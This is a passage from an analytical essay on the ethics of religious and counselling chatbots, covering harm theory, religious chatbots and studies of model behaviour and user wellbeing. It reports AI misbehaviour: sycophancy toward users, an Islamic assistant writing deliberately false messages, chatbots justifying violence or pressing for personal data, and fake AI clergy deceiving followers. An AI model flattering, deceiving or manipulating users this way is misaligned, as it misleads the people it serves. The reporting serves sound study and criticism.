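The objection about bad theology partly remains, because the two sides in some religious disputes don't agree on what is accurate. The chatbot could report correctly what Catholics and Baptists each believe about the bread and wine, but if Anna asked which of them was right, no answer would strike both as accurate. The objection then becomes one about authority, as it already was for Mann and Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta.

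It is less clear whether the objection to dependence remains. A happy, well-advised user might see her chatbot as she sees her glasses, which she depends on without shame. But the company can change her chatbot overnight, while the maker of her glasses cannot change the lenses. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if he never uses it, as a slave is unfree under a kind master. On that view, a user who can no longer make decisions without her chatbot has lost some freedom to the company, however well it behaves.

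The communal objection reveals a gap in the test, which requires only that users be happier. If most of a congregation takes its troubles to the chatbot and forgets how to listen, a member who never liked chatbots has nobody to talk to. That is an ordinary harm to someone who never used the product, so a harmless chatbot must also leave everyone else no worse off. With that condition added, the objection rests on MacIntyre's claim that giving and receiving care is part of a good life, and Kaebnick's claim that people should author their morality together.

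### Mill, Feinberg and Nozick

The practice of sorting objections by harm owes most to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and added, "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill still thought people could criticise a neighbour who was living badly, and reason or plead with him, provided they did not compel or punish him.

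Mill would probably have criticised even a harmless chatbot. He wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, a comparison Leo XIV made when speaking to the priests of Rome. Mill also imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, with "even churches erected and prayers said, by machinery". He thought exchanging human beings for them would be a considerable loss. So a person can accept the harm principle and still believe that Anna gave something up.

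The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg refined the principle in four volumes on the limits of criminal law, the last of which is *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988). He held that, in the sense that matters to the law, one person harms another only by wrongfully setting back her interests. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is set back but not wronged. Anna's friend might have liked to help her that night, but Anna broke no promise by letting her sleep, so the friend has no grievance. Anna has no grievance either if she knew what the chatbot was and chose to use it.

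Feinberg accepted that some things are bad even though nobody has a grievance about them. He called some of these "free-floating" evils and thought they could hardly ever justify criminal punishment. If the surviving objections in the table are sound, they mostly describe evils of this kind, or losses a person has freely accepted.

Robert Nozick's experience machine bears on the separate question of whether Anna lost anything at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in its tank would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only feel as if they did. He added that the machine would confine them to a man-made world, while many people want to stay open to some deeper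 reality. A believer who wants to pray to God, and not just feel as if she were praying, would agree with him.

Some of that reluctance may come from attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, close to half chose to stay.

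The comparison also fits Anna badly. She knows she is using a chatbot, and if she apologises to her brother afterwards, the apology and his answer are both real. It better fits someone who spends years with a companion chatbot and feels she has a friend. Nozick's example is a good reply to anyone who says that feeling better is all that matters, but it gives little reason to think that a person loses much by having one conversation with a chatbot in the middle of the night.

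### Can people imagine a wrong without a victim?

The test asks readers to accept that nobody is worse off. Some psychologists doubt that people who disapprove of something can really do this.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that people draw on three kinds of moral thinking. The ethic of autonomy is about protecting individuals from harm and leaving them free to pursue their own goals. *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes the ethic of community as concerned with social roles, duties and dependence on other members, and the ethic of divinity as concerned with the sacred and the natural order.

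The attorneys general object almost entirely in terms of autonomy. Objections about prayer and idolatry concern divinity, and MacIntyre's argument concerns community. The argument that Anna should do her own moral thinking is also about autonomy, but it does not depend on harm, so a secular critic can use it to object to a harmless chatbot without mentioning God or the congregation.

Shweder and his colleagues asked Brahmins in the Indian temple city of Bhubaneswar about a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Brahmins rated this among the worst acts on a long list, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Jonathan Haidt found a similar division in his 1992 research, which gave adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts with no victim, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Students at elite universities mostly called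 these acts matters of convention or taste. Most other people, especially in Brazil, called them wrong everywhere, and their feelings about an act predicted their verdicts better than how harmful they thought it was.

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray (2017) dispute the idea that such judgements have nothing to do with harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, they define harm as something people perceive, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. They propose that people condemn an act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, the worse it makes them feel and the more harm they see in it. According to an article in The Psychologist, people's minds also fill in harm where there appears to be none. The Brahmins' verdict fits this theory quite well, because they believed that the son's haircut endangered his father's soul, which made the father a victim.

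The states' lawsuits also fit Schein and Gray's account. They involve a deliberate agent, OpenAI, and especially vulnerable victims, children, which may help explain why eight attorneys general talked so much about children. Religious critics often do too. If Schein and Gray are right, a critic who tries to imagine the harmless chatbot may still be picturing a lonelier Anna, and that may be why he feels something is missing. The same could be true of the parents who dislike the thought of playing their daughter a recorded bedtime story every night.

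Schein and Gray's account gives critics a good reason to distrust a bare feeling that something is wrong. It does not refute the critics' arguments, because it explains how people reach moral judgements and leaves open whether those judgements are correct. A reader might perceive harm in every case of moral deference and still be right to think, for Hills's reasons, that deferring leaves a person without understanding.

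Other psychologists think the theory explains too much. In a reply from SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, they ask whether the promise to reduce all of morality to harm is too good to be true. Anna's case illustrates the worry. She both made the choice and bore the loss, and nobody set out to damage anyone. One can still call the company the agent and her study group the victim, but with standards that loose, one can find a victim for anything. If "harm" covers the loss of any good thing, then saying that chatbots harm people by weakening community only means that community is good and chatbots weaken it. That definition also puts a poorly attended Thursday meeting in the same category as a teenager's suicide.

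Schein and Gray can answer that they treat harm as a matter of degree, with the suicide at one end and the Thursday meeting near the other. That answer works for the meeting but is less convincing for idolatry, which many Christians consider far worse than a broken leg even though it causes no physical injury. Schein and Gray would say that these Christians see damage to the sinner's soul, and many Christians would agree. For those believers, a chatbot that tempted people into idolatry could never be harmless.

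For the test to be useful to everyone, "harm" must therefore be limited to injuries that believers and unbelievers both recognise, such as illness, deception, lost money, exposed secrets and misery. Something of value may still be missing when a chatbot is harmless in this sense, but the critic must explain what it is without relying on the urgency of the states' lawsuits.

### What each objection can justify

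A person needs very little justification to give up chatbots herself. If Anna comes to believe that she should search for her own words when she prays, she can stop asking a chatbot for prayers without proving to anyone that she is right. Any objection in the table is reason enough if it persuades her.

A congregation's rules need reasons that its members share, but outsiders don't have to agree with them. A church can tell its pastors not to hand counselling to a chatbot on the grounds that God calls people to care for one another. The communal argument supports such rules particularly well, since one member who abstains alone achieves almost nothing. But the rules are fair only if members can leave without ruining their lives. An adult who joined the Gur Hasidim knowing their rules is in a different position from a 17-year-old who was born among them and has no other friends.

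A chatbot's design affects people with different beliefs. Some changes should offend nobody, such as stopping a "therapist" chatbot from claiming to have lived through its user's troubles. A developer could also offer a Socratic setting to users who want one. RAND wants religious leaders to help shape how these tools handle questions of faith. Their help would improve some answers, but a default that suits religious leaders may not suit others. A chatbot that always told people to call their pastor would annoy an atheist and could endanger a woman whose pastor was protecting her abuser.

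Law needs the most justification, because it binds people who reject the reasons for it. The states' main claims meet Mill's standard. He allowed laws against fraud, and he said his principle did not protect children from interference for their own good. He also thought a passer-by could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man did not want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, a legislature can require a chatbot to warn users of dangers they would want to know about.

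The states have nevertheless brought a few of the religious critics' concerns into court. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), which carries the Nebraska attorney general's announcement, lists damage to critical thinking and the promotion of unhealthy relationships among ChatGPT's effects. Arizona alleges that OpenAI hid its use of anthropomorphism (making the product seem human) to foster dependence. A judge can decide whether a company concealed something or whether a skill declined, but to rule that an adult's open and happy friendship with a chatbot was unhealthy because friends ought to be human, she would have to choose between views of the good life.

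Liberals think the state should not decide for adults whether to seek counsel from a chatbot. A law that banned chatbot counsel because people ought to take their troubles to one another would impose MacIntyre's philosophy even on people who are content to live alone. Religious people have their own reason to worry, because a government that could ban chatbots on the grounds that adults should think for themselves could also use Kant's complaint about pastors to restrict the confessional.

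Some philosophers reply that no government is neutral about the good life. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the state may support valuable ways of living, as long as it respects people's autonomy. Governments already pay for libraries and parks partly because they think people live better with them. They could pay for more hospice chaplains and night-time helplines without forbidding anyone to use a chatbot. This seems the best policy to draw from the argument about community, because it gives lonely people an alternative before asking them to give anything up.

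Mill considered a similar problem in writing about Sunday laws. He rejected any law that made people keep the Sabbath because God required it. But he accepted one that closed most workplaces on the same day each week, because a worker could not safely take the day off unless the others did too. He would not let the law decide what people did with their free time. On his reasoning, a legislature could protect Thursday evenings so that Anna's study group could meet, but could not stop her from staying at home with her chatbot.

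## How religious chatbots and general models behave in practice

No one has built a harmless chatbot, but churches, companies and enthusiasts have released many imperfect religious ones. In 2026, several research teams tested how general models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer moral and religious questions.

### Father Justin and the AI Jesus of Lucerne

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, a conservative advocacy group in California, launched Father Justin, a chatbot designed to answer questions about Catholicism. It appeared on screen as an animated priest in front of the basilica of St Francis in Assisi. Religion News Service reported that at least one user confessed to it and received what sounded like absolution. Catholics believe that only a priest can absolve sins, so they would not consider a chatbot's absolution valid, however good the software.

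The program also made ordinary mistakes. Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026) mentions complaints that it had said siblings could marry and babies could "get baptised with Gatorade". Catholic Answers dropped the title "Father" and now presents the character as Justin, a lay theologian. It admitted it had not expected anyone to seek absolution from a chatbot.

Dropping the title "Father" ended the claim to priestly authority, which was the most serious problem for Catholics. It did less to address the Vatican's warning against presenting an AI system as a person, since Justin still has a face and a name. Catholic Answers could fairly reply that it never hid that Justin was an AI. The user who confessed to Justin probably knew this too, so a clearer label might not have stopped him.

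Later that year St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in its confessional booth as an experimental art installation with a local university. The chapel told visitors they were not making a confession. Marco Schmid, a theologian there, was still surprised by how seriously they took it. Some thanked the chatbot, which people do not do with a computer, he said in remarks carried by Brewminate. About two thirds of the 230 or so visitors who left feedback called the experience spiritual.

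Visitors who felt moved may have been more likely to leave feedback, and people who enter a confessional half expect something to happen there. Someone who thinks counsel must come from a person will say that the seriousness came from the visitors themselves, as it did with ELIZA's users. The chapel contributed to it by choosing a confessional as the setting.

### Chatbots that draw on religious documents

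Longbeard, a technology company, built Magisterium AI to avoid bad theology, and claims it has up to 100,000 users a month. Ben Brasch reported in The Washington Post that its only sources are 27,000 documents connected with the Church. That is far too little text to teach a capable model to write. Systems of this kind usually search a library for relevant passages and give them, with the user's question, to a model that already writes well. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Sanders, wants to go further. After trying to adapt commercial models, he concluded that only a model trained from scratch could be properly faithful to the magisterium, the Church's teaching authority.

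If Anna were Catholic, such a program could show her where the Church allows patients to refuse treatment that is more burdensome than helpful. It could not tell her whether her father found his treatment burdensome, and she would still not have spoken to her brother.

Other builders care about more than accuracy. Adam Fenton, a researcher at Coventry University, asked "Apostle Stephen", the chatbot of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, for details of its congregations in Coventry. It asked for his name, email address and phone number, and persisted when he declined. Then it listed seven steps to being born again, led him in a prayer for salvation, and asked for his details again. Marcos Cruz wanted religious chatbots to send people to a parish, but this one did not give Fenton an address.

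Fenton and his colleague Chris Shannahan, a political theologian and Methodist minister, call these programs "godbots". They worry less about official assistants like Apostle Stephen than about unofficial chatbots that give spiritual guidance. When they tried some Hindu chatbots, they got replies that justified violence as the user's duty. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna tells a warrior who is reluctant to fight his own relatives that he must do so. A chatbot can follow its scripture and still give a modern user terrible advice. This supports Liz Bucar's view that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it. The Sikh designers of KhalsaGPT stopped active work on it because they feared it would give wrong answers on sensitive matters, much as the makers of HadithGPT had withdrawn theirs.

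Fenton and Shannahan also interviewed 28 religious leaders in Britain. A rabbi told them that a bot cannot hold the hand of a dying person. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, predicted that local clergy would be "picking up the pieces" when chatbots failed people. He may be right, but the interviews record what leaders expect, not what happened to people who used godbots. The most practical idea came from a Quaker who develops chatbots for the British government and measures their success by how little time people spend with them.

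That measure would suit an app such as Harry Plantinga's Journee, which is for centring prayer, in which a Christian sits in silence and returns to one chosen word whenever her mind wanders. Software can explain the method and time the session, but the user has to do the praying, so the objection to delegating prayer hardly applies unless she becomes unable to pray without the app.

### Monks and rabbis who do not exist

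Yang Mun is an AI-generated character who appears on Instagram as an elderly monk in a saffron robe. He has more than 2.5 million followers there, and his website sells books and a healing program. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through his page with a reporter from Religion News Service and could not find a notice that he is AI-generated. She did find a video whose advice for back pain was to drink coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days.

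Rabbi Goldman, another AI character, gained 1.5 million followers with videos that promised to explain why Jews are rich and directed viewers to a $9 guide to making money "like the Jews". Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism". Instagram has since removed the account. Navon does not object to an openly artificial tool that helps people study Jewish law.

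A harm-based critic can object to both characters because their makers deceived people and took their money. Labels would help prevent such deception. Shaykh AI, for example, which draws on the teachings of a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, tells users that it is neither human nor a spiritual authority.

The followers who felt better are harder to explain. Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026) describes comments thanking Yang Mun for his help. Saahera Ashraf, a 32-year-old in Toronto, had saved several of his posts. One lesson, which a real monk might well have taught, was that people should forgive their parents, their former partners, anyone else who has hurt them, and themselves. Whether a follower kept or deleted that lesson after learning that Yang Mun wasn't real would show whether the words were enough for her or she had valued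 them partly because she thought an old man had learned the lesson by living.

### What general models leave out

General models seldom mention religion unless the user does. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish universities. The researchers put 150 questions to 27 models, with no information about the user. The questions were ones people had typed to ChatGPT, such as how to practise forgiveness, plus some from faith communities, and none mentioned religion directly. Another model marked the answers, giving full marks for any reference to a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation. The average score was 0.084, so about eight answers in 100 contained such a reference.

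The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect some religious content in an answer. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results by topic.

| Topic | Human ratings that expected religion | Model answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

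The researchers' choice of questions exaggerates this gap. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most, so the eight percent does not estimate how often models mention religion in general. The survey also asked about a conversation between "two ordinary people", and people might expect something different from a chatbot. Across all 343 questions, the average rating was close to "maybe".

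Some of the marking is odd too. GPT-5.4 scored zero on "How old is the universe?" for giving the age and the evidence for it. It also scored zero for its advice to someone who regretted a year of mistakes, though it suggested a "spiritual advisor" among other people to talk to. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as an abstract subject and neglect it in practical troubles such as grief, but in the table the models mentioned religion most often in answers about grief.

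Despite these faults, the study found a real omission. David Wingate, who leads the research, told Sinai and Synapses that models would suggest friends, family and books to a grieving person but not a pastor, rabbi or imam. He would settle for a closing sentence that offered a religious perspective, which might have reminded Anna of her Thursday group. His best argument is more social than doctrinal. He wants a chatbot to send people with hard questions to other people, and a congregation is one place to find them.

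### Advice about changing religion

In a second study from the consortium, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell each of 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life and now felt drawn to another. The study covered all 182 possible moves between 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, which produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people rated a sample of 28 answers, and their ratings were mostly within a point of GPT-5.4's.

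For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving from the average rating for joining. If a model averaged 5 when people wanted to become Sikhs and 4 when Sikhs wanted to leave, its preference for Sikhism was +1. A model that treated joining and leaving alike would score zero for every religion, and none of the models did.

On average the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage a Jehovah's Witness to leave were 58 percent higher than for a Catholic. Claude models tended to discourage any change, while most others tended to encourage it. Buddhism's average was almost even only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

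Wingate called the unevenness indefensible and said he wanted "zero bias". The paper takes no position on whether it is bias, which seems right, because religions differ in what they ask of their members. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about failed prophecies and the psychological harm that former members report. If the warning was accurate, omitting it just to treat all religions alike would have made the advice worse. A fair adviser would also mention comparable harms in other religions, and Wingate's complaint would be justified if a model raised them only for unpopular ones.

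Users would have trouble noticing any of this because each sees only the answer to their own question. The study therefore gives some support to Leo XIV's fear that seemingly objective answers carry their makers' assumptions, even if the makers never chose them. Wingate suspects that nobody at the companies had checked for this.

### Referring people to human help

Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, measured whether chatbots send users to someone else, which matters to anyone who fears that chatbots will replace people. The measurement was part of FMG-BENCH, a test from the nonprofit institute Fide AI. The test has 120 scenarios: 25 on core Christian doctrines, 35 on matters that divide churches, 25 on lesser disputes, and 35 on pastoral troubles such as grief, addiction and abuse.

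Chao gave these scenarios and some reworded versions to 14 models under four sets of instructions. Three other models scored the 8,792 answers on a 100-point scale. The average score was 87.2 with no special instructions and 91.1 with instructions to reason openly, cite only what the models could support, leave decisions to the user and recommend human help in cases of danger or severe distress. The score for referring people to pastors, doctors, lawyers or emergency services when needed rose the most, from 85.9 to 96.7.

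Without that guidance, the judges found that 25 of the 2,198 answers, or about one in 90, missed a necessary referral. The failure rate was higher among answers that needed a referral, because the total includes answers about matters such as the Trinity, which did not need one. Asking models to compare Christian perspectives lowered the pastoral scores from 92.3 with ordinary guidance to 88.6.

AI judges may be too generous. When Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, from a Southern Baptist to an Eastern Orthodox Christian, it gave lower marks than the judges in 92 percent of cases. Chao planned to have ministers and theologians check the scores. Their verdicts would still depend on the test's view of doctrine. For example, an answer that treats the Trinity as optional fails the test, but a Unitarian would mark it differently.

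### Giving way to the user

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, drew on a million real conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then checked these for sycophancy by judging whether the chatbot had been willing to disagree, hold its position when challenged, and speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. When users pushed back, the rate across all topics was 18 percent, twice the rate when they did not.

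ThePrint explains that the figure for spirituality includes conversations about tarot and astrology, in which Claude sometimes played the fortune teller and predicted what the user hoped to hear. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would answer a question about prayer. Spirituality made up less than 5 percent of guidance conversations, so Anthropic worked on relationships first. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it.

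The figure for relationships matters more to Anna. One common failure was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. A harm-based critic feared that Anna's chatbot would do this when she told it about her brother.

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), named after the Arabic word for a companion, tested how well chatbots advising Muslims stand up to pressure. The researchers wrote 140 dilemmas based on a classical collection of texts about virtue. After each chatbot's first answer, a simulated user applied one of six kinds of pressure, such as flattery or "if you cared about me you'd help". Two models scored the answers from −1 to +1, on a scale based on a hadith that compares good company to a perfume seller and bad company to a man working a bellows, who may burn your clothes.

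On average, all eight systems gave worse advice under pressure, and insistence and personal appeals worsened it most. With no information about the user's faith, GPT-5.5 ended with a score of +0.28 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with −0.26. Ansari, an Islamic assistant built on the same Gemini model, reached +0.48.

Religious sources did not always improve Ansari's answers. One user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had said kind things about him. Ansari found a real Islamic allowance for untruths that make peace, called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. Gemini, after receiving a one-page guide to good companionship, refused to write them and wrote truthful messages instead.

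Many users would reject some of the standards. GPT-5.5, for example, got the lowest mark for writing a final message to a chronically critical mother, a response a therapist might have thought reasonable. Muslim scholars have yet to review the scoring. Kadous also created Ansari, so he had a reason to want it to do well, though he and Olsen published its failures. They then added one instruction, that Ansari should change its manner under pressure but never its advice, and its score rose to +0.84.

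### Would better answers be enough?

Many of these failures are easy to fix, so objections that depend on them may not last long. A page of guidance, or one sentence, removed much of the weakness that Chao and Kadous and Olsen measured, and a developer could add a line about clergy in an afternoon.

Most of the people who build and test these systems have something to gain. Anthropic sells Claude and used Claude to grade it, although it published an unflattering result. The idea for the consortium came from the Latter-day Saint church, and its universities want AI to represent religion well. KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* describes a growing market, but it also describes Seiji Kumagai, a Kyoto professor who developed a Buddhist chatbot after a monk challenged him to help reverse Buddhism's decline. A builder who wants more people in temples has a different incentive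 from one who charges for chats, and his chatbot might send more people to a human teacher.

All the tests measure chatbots' replies. If Claude tells Anna to ring her brother, the transcript does not show whether she did. Anthropic found that 22 percent of people mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, but it could not tell whom anyone would have asked without Claude. A congregation could lose most of its requests for counsel to chatbots even if those chatbots scored perfectly on every test.

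About two years ago, researchers in Texas showed Swami Sarvapriyananda a system trained on more than 1,000 hours of his own lectures. It could locate the moment in a recording where he had made a particular remark, and he thought it performed very well. He uses AI himself but still denies that it can be a guru, because a guru is supposed to have lived what he teaches.

Wingate, who works to improve AI's answers, doesn't ask it about his own life. He said the research had convinced him to talk to people more, then added that this might be "a luxury belief", since he has a family and a congregation. It pained him that strangers who had asked a chatbot how to be happy might have had nowhere better to go. His interviewer, DZ Kalman, compared improving the answers to opening a safe injection site, which makes a bad habit less dangerous without approving of it. The comparison fits someone who avoids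 a pastor they could call, but it is unfair to someone who has nobody, because a good answer may be the best help available to them.

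## What controlled experiments have found

Experiments on users come closer to showing what happens to people after a conversation than tests of a chatbot's replies do. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else, so the groups start out roughly alike. Any later difference between the groups is then probably due to what they did rather than to traits that draw some people to chatbots.

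### Loneliness and time with other people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned both how participants used the chatbot (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an expressive one) and what they discussed (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked).

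People who spoke to the chatbot ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The regression coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. These comparisons are also imperfect because they adjust for the time people spent chatting, which the assignment itself affected.

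On average, participants became a little less lonely over the month and socialised a little less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, which means compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. This result sounds the worst for chatbots, but it did not come from random assignment, since participants chose how long to chat. The average was about five minutes a day, and one person averaged nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but does not rule out other causes. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away in the second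 week might both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier.

Unlike Fang's trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. The study assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

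After one week and again after two, the Replika users reported more desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game players did. After the first week they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, against 1.46 for the players. The difference had disappeared by the last day. While it lasted, it ran opposite to Leo XIV's fear that simulated care would gradually dull the desire for human connection. However, the questions did not specify human company, so some of these people may have wanted more time with Replika.

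Participants who began with a stronger desire to connect were more likely to attribute feelings or consciousness to Replika. Those who did so were also more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with other people, but they did not score differently on the separate measure of social health. The experiment did not assign participants to see Replika as human-like, so perhaps some people think well of both chatbots and what chatbots do for them. A few participants also attributed mental states to the word games.

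The trial's main weakness is that only 78 people finished in the Replika group, too few to detect a small effect. The trial offers little support for the fear that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. Four weeks after it ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing.

Replika users might have stayed longer with a different chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a chatbot's behavior by altering a model. They identified a pattern in its internal calculations associated with seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted that pattern to make the model warmer or colder. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to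 ten minutes every weekday.

The warmer versions increased people's sadness when conversations ended and their desire for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They did not measurably improve emotional health or social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. As the month went on, participants felt less understood but grew sadder at the thought of losing the chatbot. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, because people found the warmest one off-putting.

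Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one more will develop this pattern. These findings support the objection about dependence better than the one about displacement, since attachment rose and social health stayed the same. However, the trial compared chatbots with one another, and its only participants without daily access had joined a separate study to which they were not randomly assigned.

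A chatbot with a different purpose did better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Sunnie, a well-being chatbot, at three American institutions. Sunnie holds brief conversations and then recommends activities, which makes it closer to an aid than to a substitute. Students with access to it reported a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness than students on a waiting list. This comparison can exaggerate the benefit, because people on a waiting list know they are missing something.

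### A chatbot or another student

None of these trials compared a chatbot with a person, the comparison that matters most to a congregation. Li (2025) made that comparison in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a study of 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student. Others texted Sam, a chatbot Li's team had designed to be an ideal friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

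The students who texted another student became about nine percent less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted the chatbot Sam were no less lonely at the end than those who kept the journal, although Sam improved their mood for a while. A user could therefore truthfully say that the chatbot made her feel better each night and still be just as lonely two weeks later.

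Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words cannot explain the result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) quotes Li's explanation that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The students expressed less empathy to Sam than other students did to their human partners. Fortune (2026) quotes a different explanation from the psychologist Nicholas Epley, that chatbot conversations do not give people the sense of being known by someone. MacIntyre would favour Li's explanation and Buber perhaps Epley's, but the trial was not designed to test one against the other.

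Some of the benefit of texting a stranger may also have come simply from meeting a possible friend on campus, which no chatbot could offer. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. They could also invite each other to things, and a third of them swapped contact details at the end.

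The students were not very lonely at the start, and they had thousands of other young people around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. For Anna, the result is a good argument for Thursday's study group, but it is less relevant to her using a chatbot at two in the morning, when her alternative was lying awake.

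### Where people turn the next time

The claim about displacement concerns people's habits, so what they would do next time matters as well as how they feel. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. A computer then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their answer, for a five-minute typed conversation. The main analysis covered 944 people, who talked to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or a stranger.

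People rated the AI above the stranger only if they had wanted the AI. The AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted them, so the difference came from how people received them. This makes high ratings weaker evidence that chatbots comfort people better than people do.

A single conversation also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. People who had asked for an AI but got a person were more willing to choose a person afterwards, which should encourage a congregation whose members are reluctant to talk.

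Shi and colleagues then looked again at the 981 people in Fang's trial. Before and after the month, participants had said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with a human and, separately, with an AI, so they could pick both.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose a human, before and after | Would choose an AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 83% → 72% | 32% → 43% |
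| Anything they liked | 81% → 75% | 25% → 34% |
| Impersonal | 83% → 82% | 20% → 19% |

Participants were randomly assigned personal or impersonal topics, so the season cannot explain why those with personal topics changed so much more. Of these results, this is the strongest experimental support for displacement. It also suggests that what people use chatbots for matters more than whether they use them, as critics who distinguish looking up facts from seeking counsel would expect.

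But these participants reported a preference, and nobody checked whom they actually went to. Most people in every group would still choose a human. In the personal group, interest in human help fell by about ten percentage points in a month, and that decline could level off, continue or reverse once the daily reminders stopped.

### Willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

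Participants whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the two imagined disputes, they were 28 and 21 percent less willing to do these things than participants who read a critical reply. In the live conversations, the difference was 10 percent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

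A sycophantic chatbot might therefore have made Anna a little less likely to ring her brother. The supportive replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so asking for the best reasons on her brother's side may have protected Anna somewhat, though the experiments did not test this.

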